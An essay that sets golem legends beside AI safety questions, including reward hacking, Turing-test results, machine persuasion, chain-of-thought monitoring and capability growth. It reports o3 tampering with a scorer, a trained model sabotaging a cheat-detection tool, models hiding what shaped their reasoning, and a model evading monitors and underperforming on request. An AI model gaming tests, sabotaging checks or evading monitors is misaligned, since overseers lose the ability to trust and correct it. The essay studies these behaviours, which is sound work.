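Writers on AI have argued for years over whether the Eulenspiegel case could arise in a highly capable machine. In the usual scenario, someone tells an AI to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that this scenario was confused. A machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know a huge amount about people, including that the drip would horrify them and that its programmers never intended it. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat one line of its own reasoning as infallible even though everything else it knew contradicted the conclusion. Such a machine, he said, would make similar mistakes in everything else, including engineering and strategy,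 and so would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

Rob Bensinger had already answered an earlier form of this argument in a LessWrong post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He separates what a machine believes from what it is trying to do. A capable machine will work out what its programmers meant, because that is a fact about the world and often a useful one, but whether it acts on that fact depends on its goals. If its goal is a certain quantity of dopamine, learning that the programmers are appalled changes its predictions about them but not its goal.

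He also argued that programmers have to give the machine its goals while it is still too simple to understand a request like "do what we mean". By the time it can understand the request, it already has goals, and judged by those goals it has no reason to replace them.

Loosemore and Bensinger disagree about whether ignoring the programmers' intention is a mistake in reasoning. If it is, Loosemore is right that a machine prone to such mistakes should be bad at other things as well. On Bensinger's account it is not a mistake, so it is not evidence about the machine's competence elsewhere. Eulenspiegel is a simple counterexample to Loosemore, because he understands what his orders are meant to achieve, ignores it, and is still a competent baker. So Bensinger is right about what is possible, but how often it happens depends on how people build the machines.

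Language models are built in a different order from the one Bensinger assumed. Developers first train them to predict huge amounts of human text, which gives them a good grasp of what people usually mean. Developers then train them to follow instructions and behave well, so this second stage can build on an existing understanding of what the user wants. Matthew Barnett, in the LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values was a real reason to revise earlier views, because it showed that part of the problem was easier than earlier writers had suggested. Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that the difficulty they meant was getting a capable machine to care about human values, and that they had never expected it to fail to understand them.

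The timing argument is much weaker for language models than it was for the machines people imagined in 2013. A current model asked to fetch water for a barrel will give a sensible answer about when to stop. But a model that understands a request can still fail to act on it, and there has been direct evidence of this since 2025.

### Models that cheat on tests

Researchers mostly call this reward hacking, which is specification gaming where the objective is a training reward or a test score. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described a series of cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025).

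In one of METR's tasks, a model has to make a program run faster without changing its results. OpenAI's o3 wrote code that searched the running test's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off a step that the scoring program needed to time the work properly. As a result, o3 got an excellent score without making the program any faster.

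The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR found it in 39 of 128 runs by o3 (about 30 percent) on a set of AI research problems, but found only 8 cases in 1,087 runs (under 1 percent) on a larger and more general set of software tasks. METR's likely explanation is that the models could see the scoring code in the research problems and usually could not in the others. The 30 percent figure therefore shows what o3 tended to do when it had the chance, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use, where there is often no visible scorer.

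METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of solution was in line with what the user intended, and o3 answered no every time. That rules out a simple misunderstanding. It doesn't prove that o3 considered the user's wishes while writing the code, since people can also recognise afterwards what they didn't consider at the time. But o3 had the information it needed to recognise what the user wanted, and it did not act on it.

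Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied what this sort of training does to a model. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as a command that ends the test program early and makes it report success. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheats, and the model learned to cheat.

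At about the time the model learned this, it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had trained. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety tool that detects this kind of cheating, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 percent of attempts.

The most useful result for telling the failures apart came when the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The score and the cheats were the same, but cheating no longer went against what the model took its instructors to want. A model that takes a bad measure at face value is apparently safer than one that exploits the measure while treating this as forbidden.

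The researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats worked, so we can't tell from the study how often ordinary training produces such a model. The study is good evidence about what happens once a model has learned to cheat.

By 2026 the cheating was distorting the measurements. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes.

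METR did not regard these figures as robust, and had already said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger numbers shouldn't be taken as real lengths of time. The gap between the figures is still informative, because it comes from how evaluators decide what counts as doing the work. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest for the same model on the same tasks. In the barrel example, the carrier's record would be either 11 barrels or 270, depending on whether wedging the float counts.

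The golem is a poor illustration of any of this. Yossele's failure is the first kind, where the listener doesn't really understand the order, and that is the kind language models have done most to reduce. He does not optimise anything, he never tampers with the barrel, and in the 2008 retelling he stops as soon as the rabbi arrives. Eulenspiegel is much closer to o3, except that he baked the owls to make a fool of the baker. The cheats got o3 a higher score, and METR's results give no reason to think it had anything against its users.

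## What does the golem's silence mean, and what changes when machines speak?

Yossele, the golem who floods the kitchen in Yudel Rosenberg's book, could have prevented the flood by asking how much water the rabbi's wife wanted, but he is mute. Muteness is a much older trait of golems than literal obedience, beginning with the man Rava made in the Talmud.

### Rava's man

The story takes up a few lines on page 65b of Sanhedrin, the part of the Talmud on courts and crimes. The rabbis are discussing magic that the Bible forbids, including a kind of necromancer who starves himself and sleeps in a cemetery so that an impure spirit will settle on him. Rabbi Akiva, an earlier sage, wept over this passage. He reasoned that if fasting can bring an impure spirit, it ought to bring a pure spirit to those who seek one, but it doesn't. He blamed sin, quoting Isaiah's words to the people that their iniquities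 have separated them from God.

Rava took hope from the same verse. He reasoned that if only sin separates people from God, the righteous could create a world, as God did, if they wished. He made a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him and got no answer. In the translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Zeira tells him, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" The next lines are about two rabbis who studied the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and produced a calf, which no one expected to speak, and ate it.

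Zeira infers from the silence that his visitor is artificial and that a fellow scholar made him. The silence is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a deaf man or a foreigner might not have answered either. Redfield (2011), in *Cooking the Books*, points out that the Aramaic uses the same verb for the reply the man does not give and for his return to dust.

Zeira's word for the makers, *khabarayya*, is harder to translate. According to Redfield, translators usually render it as "sorcerers", and a related word appears in the biblical ban that the rabbis are discussing. On that reading, Zeira is condemning magic. But Rava was a respected rabbi, and Zeira objects only after the man fails to answer. Gershom Scholem and Moshe Idel, another historian of Jewish mysticism, read the word as "fellows" or "pietists", members of the same circle of scholars. The translation in *Robot*, from Sefaria,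 an online library of Jewish texts, similarly has "one of the Sages". It also calls the man "a golem" made with "forces of sanctity", but those words are a translator's explanation, and the Aramaic has only *gavra*, "a man".

### Why couldn't he speak?

Idel reads speech as a test of the maker, an interpretation Redfield develops. Rava had claimed that only sin keeps people from having the power to create. The man he made can walk to Zeira's house but cannot talk, so by his own argument Rava is not free of sin. Many traditional commentators, including Rashi, the leading medieval commentator on the Talmud, took the story to imply that a talking man would have proved his maker righteous.

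Other readers thought the man could not speak because he had no rational soul. In the talmudic legend that calls Adam a golem, he receives a soul in the fourth hour of the day and names the animals in the sixth, so he speaks only after he has a soul. An ancient Aramaic translation of Genesis connects the two more directly, translating the "living being" that Adam becomes as "a speaking spirit". Medieval writers who believed that a golem lacked an intellectual soul could therefore explain its silence. They held that a rational soul showed itself through speech, and that a human maker could not give a golem such a soul.

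This puts a permanent limit on makers, whereas Idel's reading leaves room for a better maker. The rabbis did care about keeping that distance from God. In one late legend, God leaves Adam as a golem until the rest of creation is finished, so that nobody can say Adam helped. But the Talmud doesn't settle the matter, and Redfield lists several possible explanations, including that the golem "simply hasn't met the right maker".

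Golems were not always silent, either. In medieval legend, Jeremiah and Ben Sira make a man who speaks to warn them against what they have done, and H. Leivick's golem has long speeches on the Yiddish stage.

### The tenth man

The Chakham Tzevi's ruling that a golem cannot count toward a prayer quorum is based on this story. Azriel Rosenfeld's summary focuses on Zeira's unwillingness to kill a human being and leaves out most of the argument. The ruling, which a Sefaria source sheet on the golem gives in Hebrew and English, is about birth and usefulness.

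The idea that a golem might be like its maker's child comes from the Talmud, which treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent. Its example is Michal, King Saul's daughter, whom the Bible credits with five sons although her sister Merav gave birth to them.

The Chakham Tzevi weighs this against Zeira's destruction of the man. He says it was not murder, because he reads the biblical ban on bloodshed as covering only a person formed in another person's womb. Even so, Zeira should not have destroyed something useful, and a man who could complete a quorum would have been useful. Since Zeira did destroy him, the Chakham Tzevi concludes that the man could not complete one.

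This is a lot to conclude from one sentence by Zeira, who may not have been thinking about prayer. More surprisingly, the ruling never mentions that the man could not speak, so its reasoning would apply equally to a golem that could. The argument from the golem's lack of intelligence came from Jacob Emden, the son of the ruling's author, and from later rabbis.

The argument about the womb is a problem for Rosenfeld's view that an intelligent golem might well have counted as human. By Rosenfeld's own rule, a creature that the law permits people to kill is not legally human, and on the Chakham Tzevi's reading, the law of murder doesn't protect anyone who was not formed in a womb, however well he speaks. This is one authority's view, and the Chakham Tzevi acknowledged that the verse had other interpretations, so Rosenfeld's conclusion could still be right. But the argument is a much less favorable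 precedent for talking machines than Rosenfeld suggested.

### Machines that answer

A Talmud column in Jewish Link (2025) jokes that Rava's man said nothing because Rava had not embedded a large language model such as ChatGPT in him. The joke raises a serious question about what Zeira could have learned from a reply.

Suppose 100 people and 100 artificial men visit Zeira, and five of the people are too deaf or too shy to answer him. Everyone who answers is a person. Of the 105 who stay silent, 100 are artificial, so Zeira would be right about 95 percent of the time if he assumed a silent visitor was artificial. If each artificial man had a language model and 95 of them answered too, half of the 190 answers would come from people, and an answer would no longer help Zeira tell people from artificial men.

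His test worked because only a person could hold a conversation. Alan Turing relied on the same fact when he proposed his own test in 1950. In the original version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the human.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran this game at the University of California San Diego and first reported the results in 2025. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for five minutes. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments. Judges who could not tell the two apart would pick the machine about half the time, but they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time.

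GPT-4.5 did this only when the researchers gave it the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, its score fell to 36 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got nearly the opposite result. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in New Zealand, let judges talk for as long as they liked, and had other judges play Turing's comparison game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges identified the computer in 36 of 37 games and the man in 16 of 37, which is roughly what guessing would give.

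| Experiment | Model | Time limit | How often judges took the model for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| UC San Diego | GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| UC San Diego, later replication | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 3% (1 of 37) |

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that five-minute games are too short, and their own judges took about 14 minutes on average. But in their analysis, the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, and told it to answer formally in no more than two sentences. In San Diego, changing the instructions alone doubled GPT-4.5's score, so the instructions could explain much of the gap. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed, but it is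 a weak reason to call later passes premature.

The test has since moved beyond English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games played in Finnish, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, but the sample is too small to show whether the judges were guessing or had modest skill. Leaving out the undecided games, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

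### Does talking well show understanding?

Turing thought conversation was all the evidence of thinking that anyone could reasonably ask of a machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he pointed out that we can't look into other people's minds either. We assume they think because of how they talk and behave, so it would be inconsistent to demand more from a machine that behaves the same way. Conversation is also a demanding test, because a judge can ask for a poem and then ask why it uses one word rather than another.

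The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. When slips of Chinese writing come in, he looks up the shapes and copies out the ones the rules prescribe. People outside read fluent answers, but the man understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than he does. Critics answered that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system might understand. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know Chinese. Neither side has persuaded the other much since, because both rely on intuitions about a rulebook that nobody could write or memorise.

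In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument about systems that learn from text alone. They imagine a clever octopus that listens in on a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people stranded there. When an islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Language models have done much better than this example suggests, partly because they learn from far more text than two islanders would send. Bender and Koller may still be right that knowing how people write about bears is different from knowing what a bear is.

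Another approach is to look inside the system. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it anything about the board. They found that the model's internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces, and when they altered that encoding, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that predicting text can produce a working model of what the text is about, at least in a small, well-defined domain. Looking inside also has a precedent in golem lore. Joseph Delmedigo, a 17th-century rabbi and scientist, reported a tale in which the poet Solomon ibn Gabirol made a woman who waited on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he took her apart and showed them the pieces of wood and hinges.

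The San Diego result shows why the Turing test can't settle whether a machine understands. GPT-4.5 knew and understood the same things with the persona as without it, yet its score rose from 36 to 73 percent, so the score doesn't measure understanding. Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

Good answers are still evidence of competence, so someone who questions a model closely about chemistry will learn a fair amount about how well it can do chemistry. They will learn much less about whether it has experiences or means what it says, because a system trained on human writing would talk as if it did in either case. Rabbi Zeira could not settle that question by speaking to a model, even though it would answer him.

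### What a mute servant can't do

In Weisel's 1847 version of the Prague story, silence is one of the golem's advantages as a servant. Such servants need no food or wages, and "you can scold them and they give no answer". Norbert Wiener's gadget worshiper liked machines for the same reason. The golem's silence also protects its master, though the stories never mention this, because a golem that can't speak can't persuade anyone to do anything.

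Language models can persuade people, and the best evidence comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

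Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research, with prizes of up to £1,000 at stake. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

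The researchers then let 43 of the debaters spend two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So its advantage seems to come from delivering more information faster, and the experiment found no sign of a special rhetorical gift.

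That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody who deploys a chatbot has to slow it down. The effect also went beyond opinions, as the AI in the last experiment was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. All of this took place in text, where people can't use their faces or voices, so it is only weak evidence about persuasion in person.

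For AI safety, the most worrying audience for machine persuasion is the small group of people who audit AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a system with bad objectives could use persuasion on its auditors. Elijah of Chelm had to worry about his golem's size, but because it could not speak, it could not argue that he should leave it alone.

A mute servant can't lie either. Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models", and Temtsin and colleagues told theirs to deny being a robot if asked. They suggest using the test as a warning sign that a chatbot could take advantage of people. Since the researchers had told the models to pretend, these experiments show that models can deceive, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

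A machine that speaks can also ask what its user wants. Asking clears up misunderstandings, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's o3 from cheating, because o3 had not misunderstood.

Pirkei Avot counts asking relevant questions among the marks of the wise man. Its clod won't admit what he has not heard, and a chatbot that invents a reference resembles him more than it resembles Rava's silent man.

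### Can a machine explain itself?

Rava's man could not tell Zeira why he had come. Many language models now write out their working, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. If that text showed how the model reached its answer, people could read its reasons and catch bad ones early.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. In the other cases, the written reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the hint.

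An incomplete account can still be useful. A model can easily leave out a hint, but it is harder to plan a long piece of sabotage without writing any of it down. Developers therefore use programs to read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, and they call a model *monitorable* when this works. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

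By September 2026, chain-of-thought monitoring had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on an evaluation without being caught, it went undetected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

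These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra behaved better overall and drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That comparison is hard to interpret on its own because OpenAI's internal monitoring reads the chain of thought. If the flags depended on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would collect fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking models that do not depend on reading their reasoning.

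Part of the concern is about how Astra is built. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more of its work before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in ways people cannot read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

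## Is the growing golem a good image of AI scaling?

The experts who spoke to Fortune about GPT-6 Astra feared that models would keep getting more capable while people became less able to check them. The golem story closest to that fear is about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, whose golem grew until he could no longer reach the letter he had to erase to stop it.

### The forehead out of reach

The fullest early version of the growing golem story is in a letter by Christoph Arnold, published in 1674 in the notes to a work by the Christian scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil. On the Main Line's *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011) summarises the passage, and Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* translates much of it. Arnold begins with what he takes to be a general custom among Polish Jews. He writes that they keep a golem indoors for housework and quickly rub out the aleph on its forehead once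 it has outgrown everyone in the house.

In this part of Arnold's letter, the owners know that the golem will grow, and they erase the letter on its forehead in time. Arnold then reports that Elijah waited too long, and his golem became so large that he could no longer reach its forehead. So he told it, as his servant, to take off his shoes. When it bent down, he erased the letter, but the whole weight of the clay fell on him as he sat on his bench and crushed him.

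Jacob Emden heard a milder version from his father, around 1700 according to Culture.pl. *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (Leiman, 2007) translates it. Elijah sees the golem growing "larger and larger" and fears that it will destroy the universe. He pulls the holy name out of its forehead and it falls to dust, but it injures him as he does this and leaves a scar on his face. Elijah doesn't need the trick with the shoes because he can still reach the golem's forehead.

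The anonymous Polish kabbalist had heard of Elijah's golem from several people he respected. He writes that Elijah finally took the word from its neck "for a certain reason". He does not give the reason, but it may have been the golem's growth.

Jakob Grimm's version of 1808 follows Arnold closely but blames the disaster on the owner's carelessness in letting the golem grow so tall.

| Version | Does it grow? | Where is the word? | Can the maker reach it? | What happens to the maker? |
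|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold, 1674 | Every day | Forehead | Only by making it bend down | Crushed |
| Polish kabbalist, about 1730–1750 | Not mentioned | Hung from the neck | Yes | No injury mentioned |
| Emden, 1748 | Yes | Forehead (the holy name) | Yes | Scarred on the face |
| Grimm, 1808 | Every day | Forehead | Only by making it bend down | Crushed |

A later story in Chelm's memorial book leaves out the growth. Its golem stands in the market with an axe and kills any peasant about to beat a Jew. When the local landowner learns of its strength, Elijah leads it to the synagogue attic and takes the name of God from it. This golem looks more like Yudel Rosenberg's protector of Prague than Arnold's servant.

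Nobody knows which ending is older. Arnold's is the earliest in print, but he was repeating what he had heard about a community he did not belong to. Emden heard the story within the family, though he and his father were more distant descendants than the grandsons some accounts make them, as On the Main Line points out. The family might also have preferred a version in which the rabbi was scarred to one in which his golem crushed him. The historical record on Elijah is little help. Leiman finds him in 1564 among a group of rabbis who allowed a woman stranded in her marriage to remarry, but not much else is certain. Later writers who made him a pupil of Rabbi Loew had confused him with another Elijah, from Worms.

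The two endings differ in one way that is useful for the comparison with AI. Emden's Elijah acts while he can still reach the golem's forehead and escapes with a scar, while Arnold's Elijah does neither.

### A worked example

The golem in Arnold's letter obeys every order, even the one that kills it. It becomes dangerous because it grows taller and stronger every day, and the rabbi can stop it only by reaching a letter at the top of its body. Jewish Virtual Library attributes the danger to "the unrestrained power of the elements", the raw force of the earth it came from.

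Suppose the golem's forehead is 1 metre from the floor on the day it is made, the golem grows 10 percent a day, and the rabbi can reach 2.2 metres. After *t* days the forehead is 1.1<sup>*t*</sup> metres from the floor, so it passes his reach after log 2.2 / log 1.1 ≈ 8.3 days.

Suppose he checks it once a week. On day 7 the forehead is at 1.95 metres, and he still has 25 centimetres to spare. The golem has done nothing wrong and has been useful all week, so he lets it carry on. On day 14 the forehead is at 3.8 metres. Only the day 7 check was of any use, and there seemed to be no reason to act then.

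A step that lets the rabbi reach a metre higher gives him until day 12.2, almost four more days. A second metre gives him fewer than three more, because by then the golem is growing more centimetres a day. If he instead extended his reach by 5 percent every day, the golem would still overtake him, but only after about 17 days. He is safe for good only if his reach grows at least as fast as the golem does.

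A small change in the growth rate can also make his timetable useless. If the golem grows 10 percent on the first day, 11 percent on the second, 12 percent on the third and so on, it is 2.35 metres tall on day 7, so the first weekly check comes too late.

He also needs a way to measure it. If his measuring stick is only 1.5 metres long, the golem outgrows the stick on day 5, and on day 7 he can only record "more than 1.5 metres". He would record the same for a golem of 1.6 metres, which he still has more than three days to stop, and for one of 2.3 metres, which he can no longer stop.

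### How fast are AI systems growing?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the AI measure that most resembles the golem's height. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is about a 200-fold increase in just under three years.

Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles vary by period and by research group. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires success 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When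 AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gives roughly four months.

These doubling times lead to very different growth over a year. Doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17, doubling every four months multiplies it by 8, and doubling every 196 days multiplies it by less than 4. How often someone should check on a golem depends on which of these is right.

METR measures the horizon mostly on software tasks with a clear result that a program can score, and a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. Such a model could not necessarily take over a day and a half of somebody's job.

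Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen quickly but steadily, by 14 to 16 points a year.

METR's figures curve upward while Epoch's have climbed in roughly a straight line since 2024, but the two can be consistent. If the rabbi recorded how many times his golem had doubled in height instead of its height in metres, his record would be a straight line too. Points on Epoch's index aren't a natural unit of ability, so a straight line on it can't show whether ability is growing steadily or exponentially.

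A growing supply of computing power underlies both measures. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to spend about $725 billion that year on capital projects, mostly for AI, 77 percent more than the year before.

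### When the measuring stick is too short

The best models have already reached the 16-hour limit of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it gave the model's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

Tests with a maximum score reach their limit in a more obvious way. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned to be extremely hard. At its release in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A better model could now score at most 2.4 points higher.

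This is the position of the rabbi with the short stick, but worse. He can see that the golem is tall, even if he can't say how tall, and he can stretch out his arm to check whether he still reaches. An AI system's ability can't be seen until someone gives it a task that requires it. If every model passes a test, the results don't show whether the latest model is slightly better than the last or ten times better.

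Making tests with longer tasks also takes time. If a task takes a skilled person a month, trying it out on one takes at least a month, and a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by almost a fifth in that time.

### Does the growth have to continue?

In Arnold's story, the golem grows every day for no reason, so nothing would make it stop, but an AI trend has causes and can end when those causes do.

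Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The spending figures make this plausible. Training computation can't keep growing four- or fivefold a year unless chips get cheaper at that rate or budgets keep rising, and a budget of $725 billion can't grow 77 percent many more times before the size of the economy limits it. Better methods could make up for some of the lost growth. The measured trends have not slowed so far, which is evidence against a slowdown before 2026 but little evidence about one in 2028.

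Forecasters outside the laboratories expect a long wait for artificial general intelligence. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put its arrival at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also said recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

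The Chelm story's warning doesn't depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks they are "not a viable path" to it, and he may be right. Arnold's golem never becomes nearly as clever as a person, but it becomes dangerous by being better at one thing than the person who has to stop it. A language model that never reaches human-level intelligence could still be far better than its overseers at, say, breaking into computers.

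### Who is measuring the reach?

All these figures correspond to the golem's height. In the worked example, the time the rabbi has left depends just as much on his reach, and there is no standard measure of the equivalent for AI. Such a measure would have to cover how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether its work is correct, and whether they can stop it in time.

The limited evidence points both ways. Developers can now use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, which extends their reach somewhat as standing on a step would extend the rabbi's. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than the model before it, so developers' reach can also shrink, whereas the rabbi's arm never gets shorter.

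We can't say how close today's systems are to outgrowing human reach, or whether the answer is the same for every task, without some way to measure that reach. A proof that a computer has verified line by line is much easier to check than a business strategy whose results will take five years to appear. For the proof, human reach may be keeping up with AI's growth. The golem image has only one forehead and one arm, so it doesn't show this variation between tasks.

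### Could AI speed up its own growth?

If AI systems do some of the research that produces the next AI systems, the growth rate could rise, as it did in the example where the first weekly check came too late. The laboratories now publish figures on this.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. OpenAI's people still choose what to work on, and more than half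 of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

The companies reported these numbers about their own products. The share of code is the weakest evidence of faster research, since coding is only one part of research. Mert Demirer and two colleagues found that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their work. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

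An outside test had a similar result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. The study is small, but it is consistent with AI systems being much better at carrying out research than at judging it.

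The share of research still done by humans limits how much AI can speed it up. Suppose AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before. The project would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 80 percent it would go 5 times as fast, and at 95 percent, 20 times. The speed-up is small until nearly everything is automated and then becomes very large. The calculation is rough, because people freed from one part of the work can help with the rest, and experiments still have to wait for computers to run them. But it shows how the laboratories' figures can be rising steeply while Epoch's index keeps to its usual slope.

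It also suggests that the index could look normal until shortly before the trend changed. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether or not it succeeds, waiting for the capability trend to change before deciding how to respond would be like waiting for the weekly check.

### What the growing golem leaves out

The golem grows by itself, and the household can only choose when to end it. Developers, by contrast, decide to train each larger AI system, and they have to buy the chips and electricity first. A Russian folktale about a clay boy is closer to AI scaling in this respect. An old couple make a child out of clay, and he grows by eating their food, then their animals and finally them. He would presumably have stopped growing if they had stopped feeding him early enough. Elijah could not hold back his golem's growth in the way that several laboratories held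 back training in 2026.

Competition limits a company's freedom to stop scaling, because one that stops while its rivals continue may lose its business without making anyone safer. In Grimm's version, the owner carelessly lets the golem grow too tall, but the owners of AI systems can be careful and still feel unable to stop.

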